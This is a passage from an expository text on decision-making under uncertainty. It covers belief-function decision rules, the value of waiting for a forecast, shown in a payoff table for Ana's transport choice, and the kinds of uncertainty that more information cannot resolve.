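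Often no act has the best interval at both ends, so she needs another rule. Philippe Smets proposed sharing each mass equally among the members of its set and then maximizing expected utility. This always gives an answer, but it has the same problem as equal weighting, because the shares depend on how finely the description divides the set.

Denœux notes that belief functions are also useful when the states have exact probabilities but the acts or states are described so coarsely that an act yields a set of outcomes in a single state. Economists have used such sets to represent unforeseen contingencies. But an agent needs a rule for sets only when she doesn't control which outcome in the set she will get. If the outcome of "take the bus" is unsettled only because Ana hasn't said which bus, she should split that row into one row for each bus.

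### Which gaps more information would close

Ana can treat getting more information as another act. Suppose she can delay booking next month's transport until a reliable forecast arrives, and that delaying lowers her payoff by 1. She would choose the motorbike if the forecast was for a dry road and the train if it was for snow or flood.

| | Dry | Snow | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: train | 4 | 4 | 4 |
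| *b*: motorbike | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| *c*: van | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for the forecast | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Waiting for the forecast dominates the van, so Ana can reject the van without using probabilities. If the forecast were free, waiting would yield (12, 4, 4) and dominate all three original acts. Minimax regret recommended the van when there was no forecast, but someone who can get a forecast cheaply should do so before debating which rule to use.

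Many of the other gaps are of this kind. Ana could ask the two courier firms whether the same traffic delays them both. The conservationist could test whether the moth eats native plants, once she thinks of that possibility. The professor could count how many reviews he has promised and how many he has written.

Other gaps remain after every such question has an answer. If Hájek is right, no investigation can reveal how an untossed coin would have landed, because there is no such fact. Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks, can know which prizes are on offer and still have no preference between them. Without a forecast, two people who agree about every number in Ana's table may still disagree about whether to book the train or the van, because one cares more about the worst outcome and the other about missed opportunities.

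In the two-button case, Whiff and Poof each lack only one piece of information, whether the other will push. An observer could learn this by waiting. But if each of them waits to find out what the other has decided, neither has decided yet, so there is nothing to find out.
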